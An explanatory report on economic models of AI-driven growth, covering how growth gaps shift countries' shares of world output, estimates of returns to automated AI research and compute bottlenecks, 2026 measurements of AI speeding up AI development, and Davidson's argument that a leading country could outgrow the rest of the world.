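# Models of AI-driven growth and the division of world output among countries

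## World output shares and what moves them

In some economic models of artificial intelligence (AI), machines take over research and production, and in several of these the economy grows far faster than any has before. The simplest models include only one economy, but the world has nearly two hundred, which differ in their stock of computer chips, their factories and how quickly they adopt new technology. If AI speeds up growth, does each country keep its share of world output?

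AI-driven growth changes countries' shares of world output only if some countries grow faster than others. If every economy doubled in size every year, each country's share would stay the same. Even a small difference in growth rates shifts shares a lot if it lasts.

### Measuring a country's share

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year. *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), a series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, includes the World Bank's definition of GDP as the value added by all producers resident in the country, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies. Using value added prevents double counting, because a carmaker contributes only the price of its cars less the price of the steel and chips in them. A country's world output share is its GDP divided by world GDP, which was about $118 trillion in 2025.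 Shares are calculated at market exchange rates unless stated otherwise.

To add up the output of different countries, statisticians convert it into a common unit using either market exchange rates or purchasing power parity (PPP). Market exchange rates give the number of dollars that the output's value in local currency would buy. PPP corrects for differences in local prices, so a haircut in Mumbai adds as much to the total as a similar haircut in Chicago, although it costs far fewer dollars.

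Which country ranks first depends on the unit used to measure output. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart based on the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October 2026 forecasts, puts 2026 output at $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China. TVN24's *Indie wyprzedzą Japonię. Nowy ranking światowych gospodarek* (2026) gives $4.06 trillion for India from the same forecasts. The first column below shows each figure as a share of the $128 trillion world total. The second column comes from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April.

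| Economy | Share at market exchange rates, 2026 | Share at purchasing power parity, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% | 14.6% |
| China | 16.8% | 19.6% |
| Euro area | 17.6% (whole European Union, 2030) | 11.4% |
| India | 3.2% | 8.2% |
| Low-income developing countries | below 4.5% | 4.5% |

Two entries in the market-rate column are rough. The euro area's entry is for the whole European Union, six of whose 27 members do not use the euro. It is based on IMF projections in Minfin's *Україна у 2030 році може стати 57-ю економікою світу* (2026), which put the Union's output in 2030 at about $26.5 trillion, out of $150.3 trillion for the world. The other rough entry is for the low-income group, 58 economies with a fifth of the world's people. Its share at market rates must be smaller than its 4.5% share at PPP, because PPP corrects for the low prices in poor countries. The correction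 is also large for the world as a whole. In April the IMF put world output in 2026 at $126 trillion at market rates and 223 trillion in PPP dollars.

The choice between market exchange rates and PPP depends on the purpose. A country pays for imported chips at market exchange rates, but it pays its own builders and engineers local wages, so PPP is the better guide to how much building and engineering it can do.

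GDP also assigns output to the country where it is produced, even if some of the income goes abroad. Gross national income (GNI) measures the income a country's residents receive. It equals GDP plus the income that residents earn abroad, minus the income that foreigners earn in the country. The two figures are close for most large economies. In Ireland, however, the tax arrangements of American multinationals inflated GDP so much that the central bank replaced it with a modified version of GNI in 2017.

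AI could open similar gaps elsewhere. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American AI systems tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. It is a self-described speculative essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The value added by the manufacturing counts towards German GDP because the work is done in Germany. If an American firm sells the instructions from the United States, the fee is an American export and counts towards American GDP. If an American firm owned the factory outright, the factory's profits would count towards German GDP but American national income. A country could therefore keep its share of world output while losing share of world income.

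### What a growth gap does to a share

Let Y be a country's output and R the output of everyone else. The country's share of world output is s = Y/(Y + R). The ratio of its output to everyone else's, called the odds, is s/(1 − s) = Y/R. A country with 25% of world output has odds of 1 to 3, or 0.333.

Now let the country's growth rate exceed that of the rest of the world by d per year. The ratio Y/R then grows at rate d, and after t years

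new odds = old odds × e^(dt),

where e is about 2.718. To get back to a share, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

Take a country that starts at 25%, roughly where the United States is, and follow it for 20 years:

- With a lead of 1 percentage point, dt is 0.2 and the odds rise from 0.333 to 0.407. The share goes to about 29%.
- With a lead of 5 points, dt is 1 and the odds rise to 0.906. The share goes to about 48%.
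- With a lead of 23 points, dt is 4.6, which multiplies the odds by about 99. The share goes to about 97%.

(These are continuously compounded rates. Ordinary annual rates of 25% and 2%, which are also 23 points apart, give 95% instead. At everyday growth rates the two conventions hardly differ.)

The formula does not include the world's growth rate. A country growing at 3% while the rest grow at 2% gains exactly as much share as a country growing at 31% while the rest grow at 30%. So a forecast that AI will make the world economy grow at 30% a year gives no information on its own about how output will be divided among countries.

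A country's share also rises faster in the middle of the range than near the top. Repeatedly tripling the odds takes it from 25% to 50%, then to 75%, 90% and about 96%. With a steady growth lead of 5 percentage points, each tripling takes about 22 years, so a country starting at 25% could reach half of world output in 22 years but would need about 80 years to pass 95%. To produce nearly all of world output within a few decades, a country would need an enormous growth lead or one that kept widening.

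Past gaps in growth rates were small, but they changed output shares because they lasted for decades. Voronoi's *Charted* (2026), which uses the Maddison Project's historical estimates, puts the peak American share at 29.7%, during the Second World War. The share is now 14.6% at PPP. By the formula, growing about 1.1 points a year slower than the rest of the world for eight decades is enough to halve the share in this way.

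Today's growth gaps are somewhat larger for the fast growers. Emirates 24|7's *IMF upgrades global growth outlook as AI boom offsets energy shock* (2026) reports that the IMF's October forecasts for growth in 2026 are 7.0% for India, 4.5% for China, 2.3% for the United States, 1.1% for the euro area and 3.1% for the world. If those rates held for 20 years, India's PPP share would rise from 8.2% to about 17%, China's would rise from 19.6% to roughly a quarter, and the American share would fall from 14.6% to about 12%. Such gaps rarely last that long, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast.

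When shares are measured at market exchange rates, d has to be the gap in dollar growth, which includes inflation and currency movements. For example, the IMF expects Japan to drop from the fourth-largest economy in 2026 to the sixth in 2027, behind India and Britain, and TVN24 attributes part of the drop to a yen at its weakest against the dollar in 40 years. Japan's economy doesn't have to shrink for this to happen, as Financial Express' *India to overtake Japan as 4th-largest economy in 2027* (2026) points out. A shift of a percentage point or so in a country's market-rate share over a few years may therefore have little to do with technology.

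The top of the table barely changes in ordinary forecasts. Minfin reports projections for 2030 of 25.1% of world output for the United States, 17.3% for China and 4.1% for India. The 2026 shares above come from a later edition of the IMF's forecasts, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean little, but India's gain is probably real.

AI has begun to affect which countries grow, though its effect is so far hard to separate from other causes. In October the IMF noted a growing divergence between countries that benefit from AI and countries it bypasses, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). The number of countries that account for 95% of world growth is now 32, down from 54 in the April forecasts. But over the same period, a war in the Middle East pushed up oil prices and sent several Gulf economies into deep recession. KBC's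 *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026) reports the IMF's view that growth is shifting between countries according to their exposure to both the energy shock and AI-related demand.

Countries that supply AI hardware also gain from AI investment, along with those that have the leading AI companies. The IMF expects the heavy use of imports in American AI investment to offset the boost to American growth, and some of the IMF's biggest forecast upgrades went to hardware suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. When an American firm fills a data centre with imported chips, most of their value counts towards the GDP of the countries that made them.

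### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays the same, so every doubling takes equally long. Forethought estimates that countries have doubled their output about every 30 years in recent history, which corresponds to growth of about 2.3% a year. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

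The table compares two economies that both start out growing at 3% a year. The first keeps growing at that rate, while in the second the growth rate rises in proportion to output. The second follows the curve that Forethought uses for its charts, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output and k is the constant ratio of the growth rate to output (here kY₀ = 0.03).

| Output, as a multiple of the start | Exponential: years needed | Exponential: growth rate by then | Superexponential: years needed | Superexponential: growth rate by then |
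|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 3% | 17 | 6% |
| 4 | 46 | 3% | 25 | 12% |
| 8 | 69 | 3% | 29 | 24% |
| 16 | 92 | 3% | 31 | 48% |

The two economies would be hard to tell apart for the first decade. By year 31, the first is about two and a half times its starting size and the second is sixteen times. The second economy's growth curve reaches infinity shortly after year 33, which is impossible for a real economy, so the curve can only describe the period before some physical limit or scarce input slows growth.

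Superexponential growth does not shift shares by itself either. If all countries had the same growth rate in each year, their odds would stay the same. But superexponential growth can make d grow on its own. Suppose that a country's growth rate depends on its own output, as in the formula above. Then a country with twice the output of another also grows twice as fast, which widens the gap in output, which in turn widens the gap in growth rates. Steady exponential growth has no such feedback. American output is nearly eight times British output today, and it still would be after a century of equal growth. Countries trade and copy from one another, however, so it is a strong assumption that a country's growth rate depends only on its own output.

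The usual reason for expecting acceleration is a growth feedback, a loop in which more output or better technology makes that output or technology grow faster. The literature on AI has three main ones. Better AI software speeds up AI research, which produces better software. More chips run more AI, which helps to design and pay for more chips. Higher output means more machines and robots, which do work that once needed people and so raise output again. How strong each loop would be depends on the returns to research and on bottlenecks, the inputs that nobody can expand quickly.

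Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators, drawn largely from American data, that should rise if AI were setting off explosive growth. The Lab sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". It rates seven indicators as neutral, including output growth, which is around its historical average, and three as mild evidence of takeoff.

The remaining two count as strong evidence: the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and the share of software and research in the stock of private fixed assets. Both call for some caution because the Lab compares recent values with a trend that it deliberately holds flat from 2010. A continuing upward drift can therefore count as strong evidence, and both shares were drifting upward long before current AI. Conversely, the Lab chose direct measures of economic impact over early-warning signs, so a loop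 that had only started inside AI laboratories would hardly register.

### Four expectations

Researchers disagree about how large d will become and how long it will last, and their expectations fall into roughly four groups.

Some think the leading country could outgrow all the others until it produces almost everything. Forethought believes the United States or China could probably do this after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that can do physical as well as mental work, but only if the leader made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Others, using a model of two rival blocs, expect an early lead to become lasting dominance only under certain conditions. Past a threshold in that model, no policy available to the follower restores the balance. Another worry is that countries that are slow to adopt AI will fall behind all the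 early adopters, whichever of them leads. Many economists expect national shares to change slowly, because bottlenecks will hold growth down and useful technology tends to spread. Forethought concedes that most economists do not expect even AGI to speed up growth by much.

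## How automated research and production could make growth accelerate

Economists describe growth with two equations. In one, people and machines produce goods and services, and in the other, research improves the technology they use. AI could change both. If machines could do all the work in production, growth would be fast, but it would keep accelerating only if research kept improving technology.

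### Machines in place of workers

The standard production equation is

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a),

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is labour. Economists usually set the exponent a at about one third. If a country doubles its capital without adding workers, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26%. The next doubling of capital also adds 26%, but it costs twice as much, and a larger stock of machines needs more replacement every year. Eventually replacing worn-out machines takes up everything the country invests. From then on, output per worker grows only if technology improves.

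Now suppose that robots and AI can do every task a worker can. Labour becomes something that factories build, and a shortage of workers no longer holds output back. Doubling the stock of machines then doubles output, so the equation shrinks to Y = AK, where A is the yearly output from each unit of machines. The growth rate is

growth = sA − δ,

where s is the share of output that goes into new machines and δ (delta) is the share of existing machines that wears out each year. Say that $100 of machines makes $40 of output a year, the country invests half of that, and 5% of the machines wear out. The stock gains $20 and loses $5, so it grows by 15%. A year later $115 of machines makes $46 of output, and the same sums give 15% again.

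Growth in this example is high but constant. The dollar figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. For growth to accelerate, one of the three terms has to keep changing. The share of output invested, s, cannot exceed 100%, and the rate at which machines wear out, δ, cannot fall below zero, so changes in either soon reach a limit. Sustained acceleration therefore has to come from increases in A, the output from each machine. If better technology doubled A, growth in the example would jump from 15% to 35%.

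Once machines can build copies of themselves, growth rises dramatically and workers' share of income falls. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed the models of AI that can do essentially all work, regard this effect of automated production as robust across models. Automating research would speed up this transformation, but might not produce it without automated production, because new designs still have to be turned into factories and goods. The constant growth rate depends on land, ore and energy staying plentiful. If they run short, each new machine adds less output than the last and growth slows again.

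As with any steady growth, size alone does not raise a country's share of world output, but its investment rate has a large effect. In the example, a country that invested 60% of its output instead of 50% would grow at 19% while the others grew at 15%. If it started with a quarter of world output, it would have around 40% after 20 years.

### Research that supplies its own researchers

The usual research equation goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

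growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

R is research effort and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because teams working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each percentage gain in technology takes more effort than the one before.

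With human researchers, the equation implies that steady progress requires ever more research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where growth has stayed stable only because firms and governments kept adding researchers.

AI changes the calculation because better technology then supplies more researchers. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does on a given set of chips. If the number of chips is constant and AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the research effort. R is therefore proportional to A, and the equation becomes

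growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If β is larger, progress slows even though machines do all the research. The equation therefore produces an intelligence explosion only if λ exceeds β, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to one.

The table shows how much depends on small differences between the two exponents. In each row the first doubling of efficiency takes one year.

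| λ − β | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Years to improve about 1,000-fold | Years to improve about 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 20 | 101 |
| 0 | the same | 10 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 | 7.2 |

In the bottom row, the doublings take 1 year, then 0.87 years, then 0.76 years, and so on. Those times never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the equation therefore gives unlimited efficiency after about 7.7 years.

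No real software can become infinitely efficient, since any computation takes some minimum amount of physical work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that software could improve about 100,000-fold in a software explosion starting with a model like GPT-6, but allows that diminishing returns could set in earlier. In the example, efficiency reaches that limit just before the end of year seven, when it is doubling about every five weeks. After that, AI research labour can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Most of the speed-up still happens before the limit, so whether the mathematical singularity is possible matters less than one might expect.

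### Loops that reinforce one another

The examples so far covered either production or software research alone. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) added automation to models of economic growth and derived conditions under which it would make growth accelerate or even explode. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains that they emphasised full automation because fast progress in some tasks cannot sustain growth while other essential tasks lag. Tom Davidson's 2023 model centred on computing power, and GATE, a 2025 model from the research organisation Epoch AI, linked AI development to automation across the economy.

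*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general treatment so far. In its model, progress in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Growth can accelerate when two feedback loops reinforce each other, even if growth from each loop alone would slow. Suppose that 1% more AI software capability raises the pace of software improvement by 0.7%. The pace then rises by a smaller percentage than capability does, so software's percentage growth rate falls. Suppose chips on their own behave the same way. But 1% more chips also lets labs run more AI researchers, which raises the pace of software improvement by 0.4%, and 1% better software helps to design and pay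 for chips, which raises the pace of chip production by 0.4%. When software and chips both grow by 1%, the pace of each rises by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%, and growth accelerates. If each link added only 0.2%, the total would be 0.9%, and growth would slow.

For any number of sectors, a matrix (a grid of numbers) can list how strongly each stock affects the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of its overall strength, exceeds 1. With two stocks like those above, the eigenvalue is 0.7 plus the square root of the product of the two links. Because the links multiply, losing either one removes the benefit of both. A country with excellent AI software but no chip factories keeps both links only as long as it can buy chips.

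Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors, it reached a singularity within six years. The result held when they added bottlenecks, as long as the automation of tasks advanced fast enough. Because the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, the six years should not be read as a forecast from today.

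Cunningham and colleagues apply the same method to the loop in which AI's earnings pay for more chips and data. Output in their model can mean a country's GDP or a single company's revenue, and the loop already operates at the company level. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still fund most of their spending. A company can therefore add chips quickly long before AI has much effect on national output.

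The loop inside a company could also accelerate without economic growth accelerating too. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Writing faster code for a chip is easy to check, so AI may become very good at it without getting much better at running a hospital. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Such small effects are compatible with very fast progress inside AI labs, but national shares of output depend on broad capabilities.

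Even within software, an acceleration can stall. If training a model has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, making that step a million times more efficient only halves the total computing power needed. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for reasons like these, as AI exhausts the parts of the problem that it's good at.

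### Estimating the returns to AI research

Nobody observes λ and β directly, but past data reveal their ratio. If technology has grown at a constant rate, the boost from rising research effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty of new ideas. In symbols, λ × (growth of R) = β × (growth of A), so

λ/β = growth of A / growth of R.

This ratio, the returns to research, is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. If a field's research effort and the efficiency of its software both double every year, the ratio is 1, which is the threshold.

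Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Ho and Whitfill (2025) have estimated the returns to software research. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, collected their results and added a new estimate for AI software.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
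| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. Chess and image recognition are convenient to study because they have long records, but they are also imperfect stand-ins for language models, since ideas in those fields may have become harder to find at a different pace.

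Much of the spread comes from the numerator, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly improvement in AI algorithms that range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to 10-fold, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort has tripled each year, as they assume, 1.5-fold progress gives returns of about 0.4, their own choice of threefold progress gives exactly 1, and 10-fold progress gives about 2.1. The same equation can therefore produce growth that fizzles out or explodes, depending on which published estimate of algorithmic progress a researcher uses.

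Barely crossing the threshold also has little practical effect. Suppose β is 0.5 and the returns are 1.07, so λ is 0.535. Each doubling then takes about 2% less time than the last. If the first takes a year, a 100,000-fold improvement takes nearly 14 years, compared with 16.6 years without acceleration. With returns of 1.89 and the same β, it takes less than four years. An explosion that ends before rivals could respond requires returns well above 1, but most central estimates are not far above 1.

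Estimates from the past also call for caution because staff at AI labs has grown only two- or threefold a year, whereas automation could multiply the number of "researchers" by thousands. The standard equation assumes that doubling the research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether a lab goes from 100 researchers to 200 or from 100 million to 200 million. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because researchers can usefully work on only so many parts of a problem at once. In the equation, λ would fall as R became very large. The paper's author still thinks that automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but not for the usual empirical reasons.

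### Scarce chips and tasks only people can do

AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. If AI supplied a million excellent researchers but no extra chips, they might spend most of their time waiting for computing power to run experiments.

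How much extra thinking raises research output when the supply of chips is fixed depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, however plentiful the other is. For example, if a lab in which thinking and experiments have equal weight gets 100 times as much thinking with the same chips, its research output rises 30-fold with σ = 2, doubles with σ = 0.5, and doesn't rise at all with σ = 0.

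Whitfill and Wu made the first empirical estimate of σ for AI labs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and their two models gave opposite results. In the baseline model, thinking and computing power are strong substitutes, so automated research could accelerate without more chips. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing computing power needed each year for experiments on the largest AI models, σ is close to zero. Their data on computing power and wages were limited, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

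The main question is whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a method that works on a small model also works on a large one, AI researchers can test thousands of ideas with little compute. However, there is evidence that algorithms have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. This makes it somewhat less likely that small experiments are enough, since they would miss part of the gain.

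In a survey reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) for three months. On a separate question about staff, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team. Since researchers would give up a larger share of staff than of computing power for the same benefit, computing power is presumably the scarcer input at OpenAI. Survey opinions are weak evidence, but the result fits the view that computing power matters a lot.

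A shortage of chips would not stop progress. The total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and a lab whose chips limit its research could still improve quickly as it bought more of them. But it could not accelerate through software alone, so its pace would depend on chip factories, power stations and investors.

Tadepalli's model deals with a different limit, the research tasks that AI cannot do at all. It separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power, on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Standard models merge the two, which implies that enough first-year students could replace any brilliant scientist.

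An explosion in this model needs both kinds of progress to be fast. If only efficiency improves, people doing the remaining tasks hold everything up. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks, without gaining any AI labour. How tightly the human tasks bind depends on σ again, this time between tasks. Suppose that AI can do 90% of the tasks and has unlimited computing power. If tasks must go together in fixed proportions, research output can rise at most tenfold, because people can now put all their time into a tenth of the work. At Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, which comes from GATE, the limit is more than 350-fold. (Hard-to-automate tasks can limit the wider economy in the same way.)

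To measure capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60% of the research work that only people could do before. Tadepalli then removes the part of the trend that comes from larger training runs and finds returns for capability of 3.45, far above the threshold of 1.

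The evidence for an explosion is weaker for efficiency than for capability. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI models has risen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives the figure of 1.07 in the table. In 200,000 simulated cases that varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges, 49% produced an explosion. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the data are noisy and come from the past. In the simulations, knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

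The capability result is less certain than its high value suggests. It assumes that task length alone makes research hard for AI, so that an AI can do every task below its horizon and none above it. That assumption would fail for a short task that needs good judgement about which idea to pursue. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which Whitfill and Wu's estimates cover, so a lab could pass both of the model's tests and still have too few chips to run its experiments.

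### AI's measured effect on AI research in 2026

These estimates mostly describe research by people. During 2026, evidence began to arrive on what happens when AI does part of the work.

One early test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, much of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The test was hard because the models started from code that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far.

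In September, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether AI's contribution to its own progress had become self-sustaining. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimated that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. If returns to research are 1, progress sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, a gain of about 15% per point. AI engineers' reports of their own productivity imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 50%.

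They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them had already called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% instead of 15%, its strength is about 0.6. If outside inputs, such as newly hired staff, improve AI by 1%, the better AI then adds another 0.6%, which adds another 0.36%, and so on, for a total approaching 2.5%. As long as staff and chips kept growing as before, progress would settle at about two and a half times the pace it would have without feedback, rather than keep accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a "reproduction number", like the one for epidemics. Progress can be rapid with a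 number below 1, and a system can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

The most detailed measurements come from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In August, Anthropic had said it didn't believe its models had doubled the pace of its progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report, published on 5 November, found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause of the speedup, and it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead.

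Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) Outsiders cannot properly check that number because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version. The benchmarks also cover only tasks that are easy to measure, where AI-assisted research is likely to help most.

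Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is the plausible cause. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. The central estimate of 1.9 is slightly below the threshold of 2, and the confidence interval extends well above it, so we can't tell from the estimate alone whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

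Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubling of speed doesn't show that it will compound, because a loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually produce about the same doubling and then level off. Evidence of a self-sustaining loop would require progress to keep speeding up while the supply of staff and chips stayed constant, and at present those inputs are changing fast. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power that goes to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A shift of that size could produce a large one-time speed-up, but the share cannot go above 100%. However, each new model so far seems to help more than the last, so the loop's strength is probably not constant either.

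Reports from staff at Anthropic suggest the same, though they are hard to take literally. Those who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they gave for an earlier model a few months before. Yet Anthropic's measured progress only doubled. This is probably partly because people overestimate the help they get, and partly because something other than their own work, such as the time experiments take, limits how fast the models improve.

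According to OpenAI's figures, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. People were still needed more for some kinds of work than for others. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks with the lowest success rates would limit how fast the rest could proceed.

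## The argument that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

If automated research and production make growth accelerate, a country that is slightly ahead at the start could end up far ahead, because each year of head start amounts to more output once growth is fast. Tom Davidson made this argument for Forethought in August 2025, in the essay where he imagines American AI directing German factories. He calls it speculative and says he holds its conclusions tentatively.

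Davidson asked whether a country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" through growth alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. A country that outgrew the others would not have to attack anyone or, Davidson argues, break any international norm.

The argument needs five premises:

1. After AGI, a country can turn output into labour by building computers and robots. More output brings more labour, which brings more output, and growth becomes superexponential.
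2. A country's growth rate depends on its own output, so the larger of two economies grows faster and pulls away.
3. The leader has more than half of world output, alone or with allies. (Trade between the other countries makes this necessary.)
4. The leader accepts the cost of trading less with everyone else.
5. The leader stops other countries from copying its technology.

If all five conditions hold, the leader eventually produces more than 99% of world output. Davidson is least sure of the fifth, since copying a technology is usually much easier than inventing it. He thinks a leader could meet it only with a large, well-coordinated effort, most likely by a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips or by a small group that had seized power in a coup.

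### How a head start grows

Davidson's charts use the superexponential curve

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and the growth rate always equals k times current output.

If two economies have outputs of 60 and 40 and k is 0.001, the larger one initially grows at 6% a year and the smaller one at 4%.

| Years | Larger economy: output | Larger economy: growth rate | Smaller economy: output | Smaller economy: growth rate | Larger economy's share |
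|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6% | 40 | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 15% | 67 | 7% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 60% | 100 | 10% | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 600% | 118 | 12% | 98% |

In the first ten years the larger economy gains only nine percentage points of share. It gains 12 more in the last 18 months.

In this example, the smaller economy takes eight years and four months to reach an output of 60, where the larger economy started. From then on it repeats the larger economy's path exactly, always eight years and four months behind. The gap in output explodes only because the larger economy eventually grows so much in that amount of time.

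Forethought uses the same reasoning to estimate how fast growth must become. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a country whose output is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99% of their combined output. If growth instead peaked at one doubling every ten years, the leader's share would be about 73%. Davidson thinks that doublings could eventually take only weeks, which is far faster than the leader would need to reach 99%.

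A constant lag also means that the lead disappears if growth stops. If physical limits kept both economies in the table from growing beyond 600, the larger one would reach that limit in year 15, with 86% of the total. Its share would then fall until year 23, when the smaller one would also reach 600 and each would have half.

### Does size set the growth rate?

Some theory supports the second premise. A large economy can pay for more research than a small one, so it progresses faster if countries do not share their discoveries. After AGI, a country could add researchers directly by buying chips, which would tie its rate of progress more closely to its output.

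But an economy's size affects its growth rate through research. In the model where machines build more machines, growth depends on the investment rate and the output from each machine, and a small country can match a large one on both. The returns to research determine how much size matters, and Davidson's equation assumes a strong effect, in which doubling output doubles the growth rate. If doubling output raised the growth rate by only 15%, the larger economy in the example would have 62% of output after 16.5 years instead of 98%, and would need 50 years to reach 72%.

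The equation also gives both countries the same k, but their values could differ. A country that invests more of its output, or puts AI to work sooner, would have a higher k. Because a country's growth rate is k times its output, a high k can make up for small size. If the smaller economy's k were 0.002 instead of 0.001, it would start out growing at 8%, overtake the larger one after about eight years and have 82% of output after 12.

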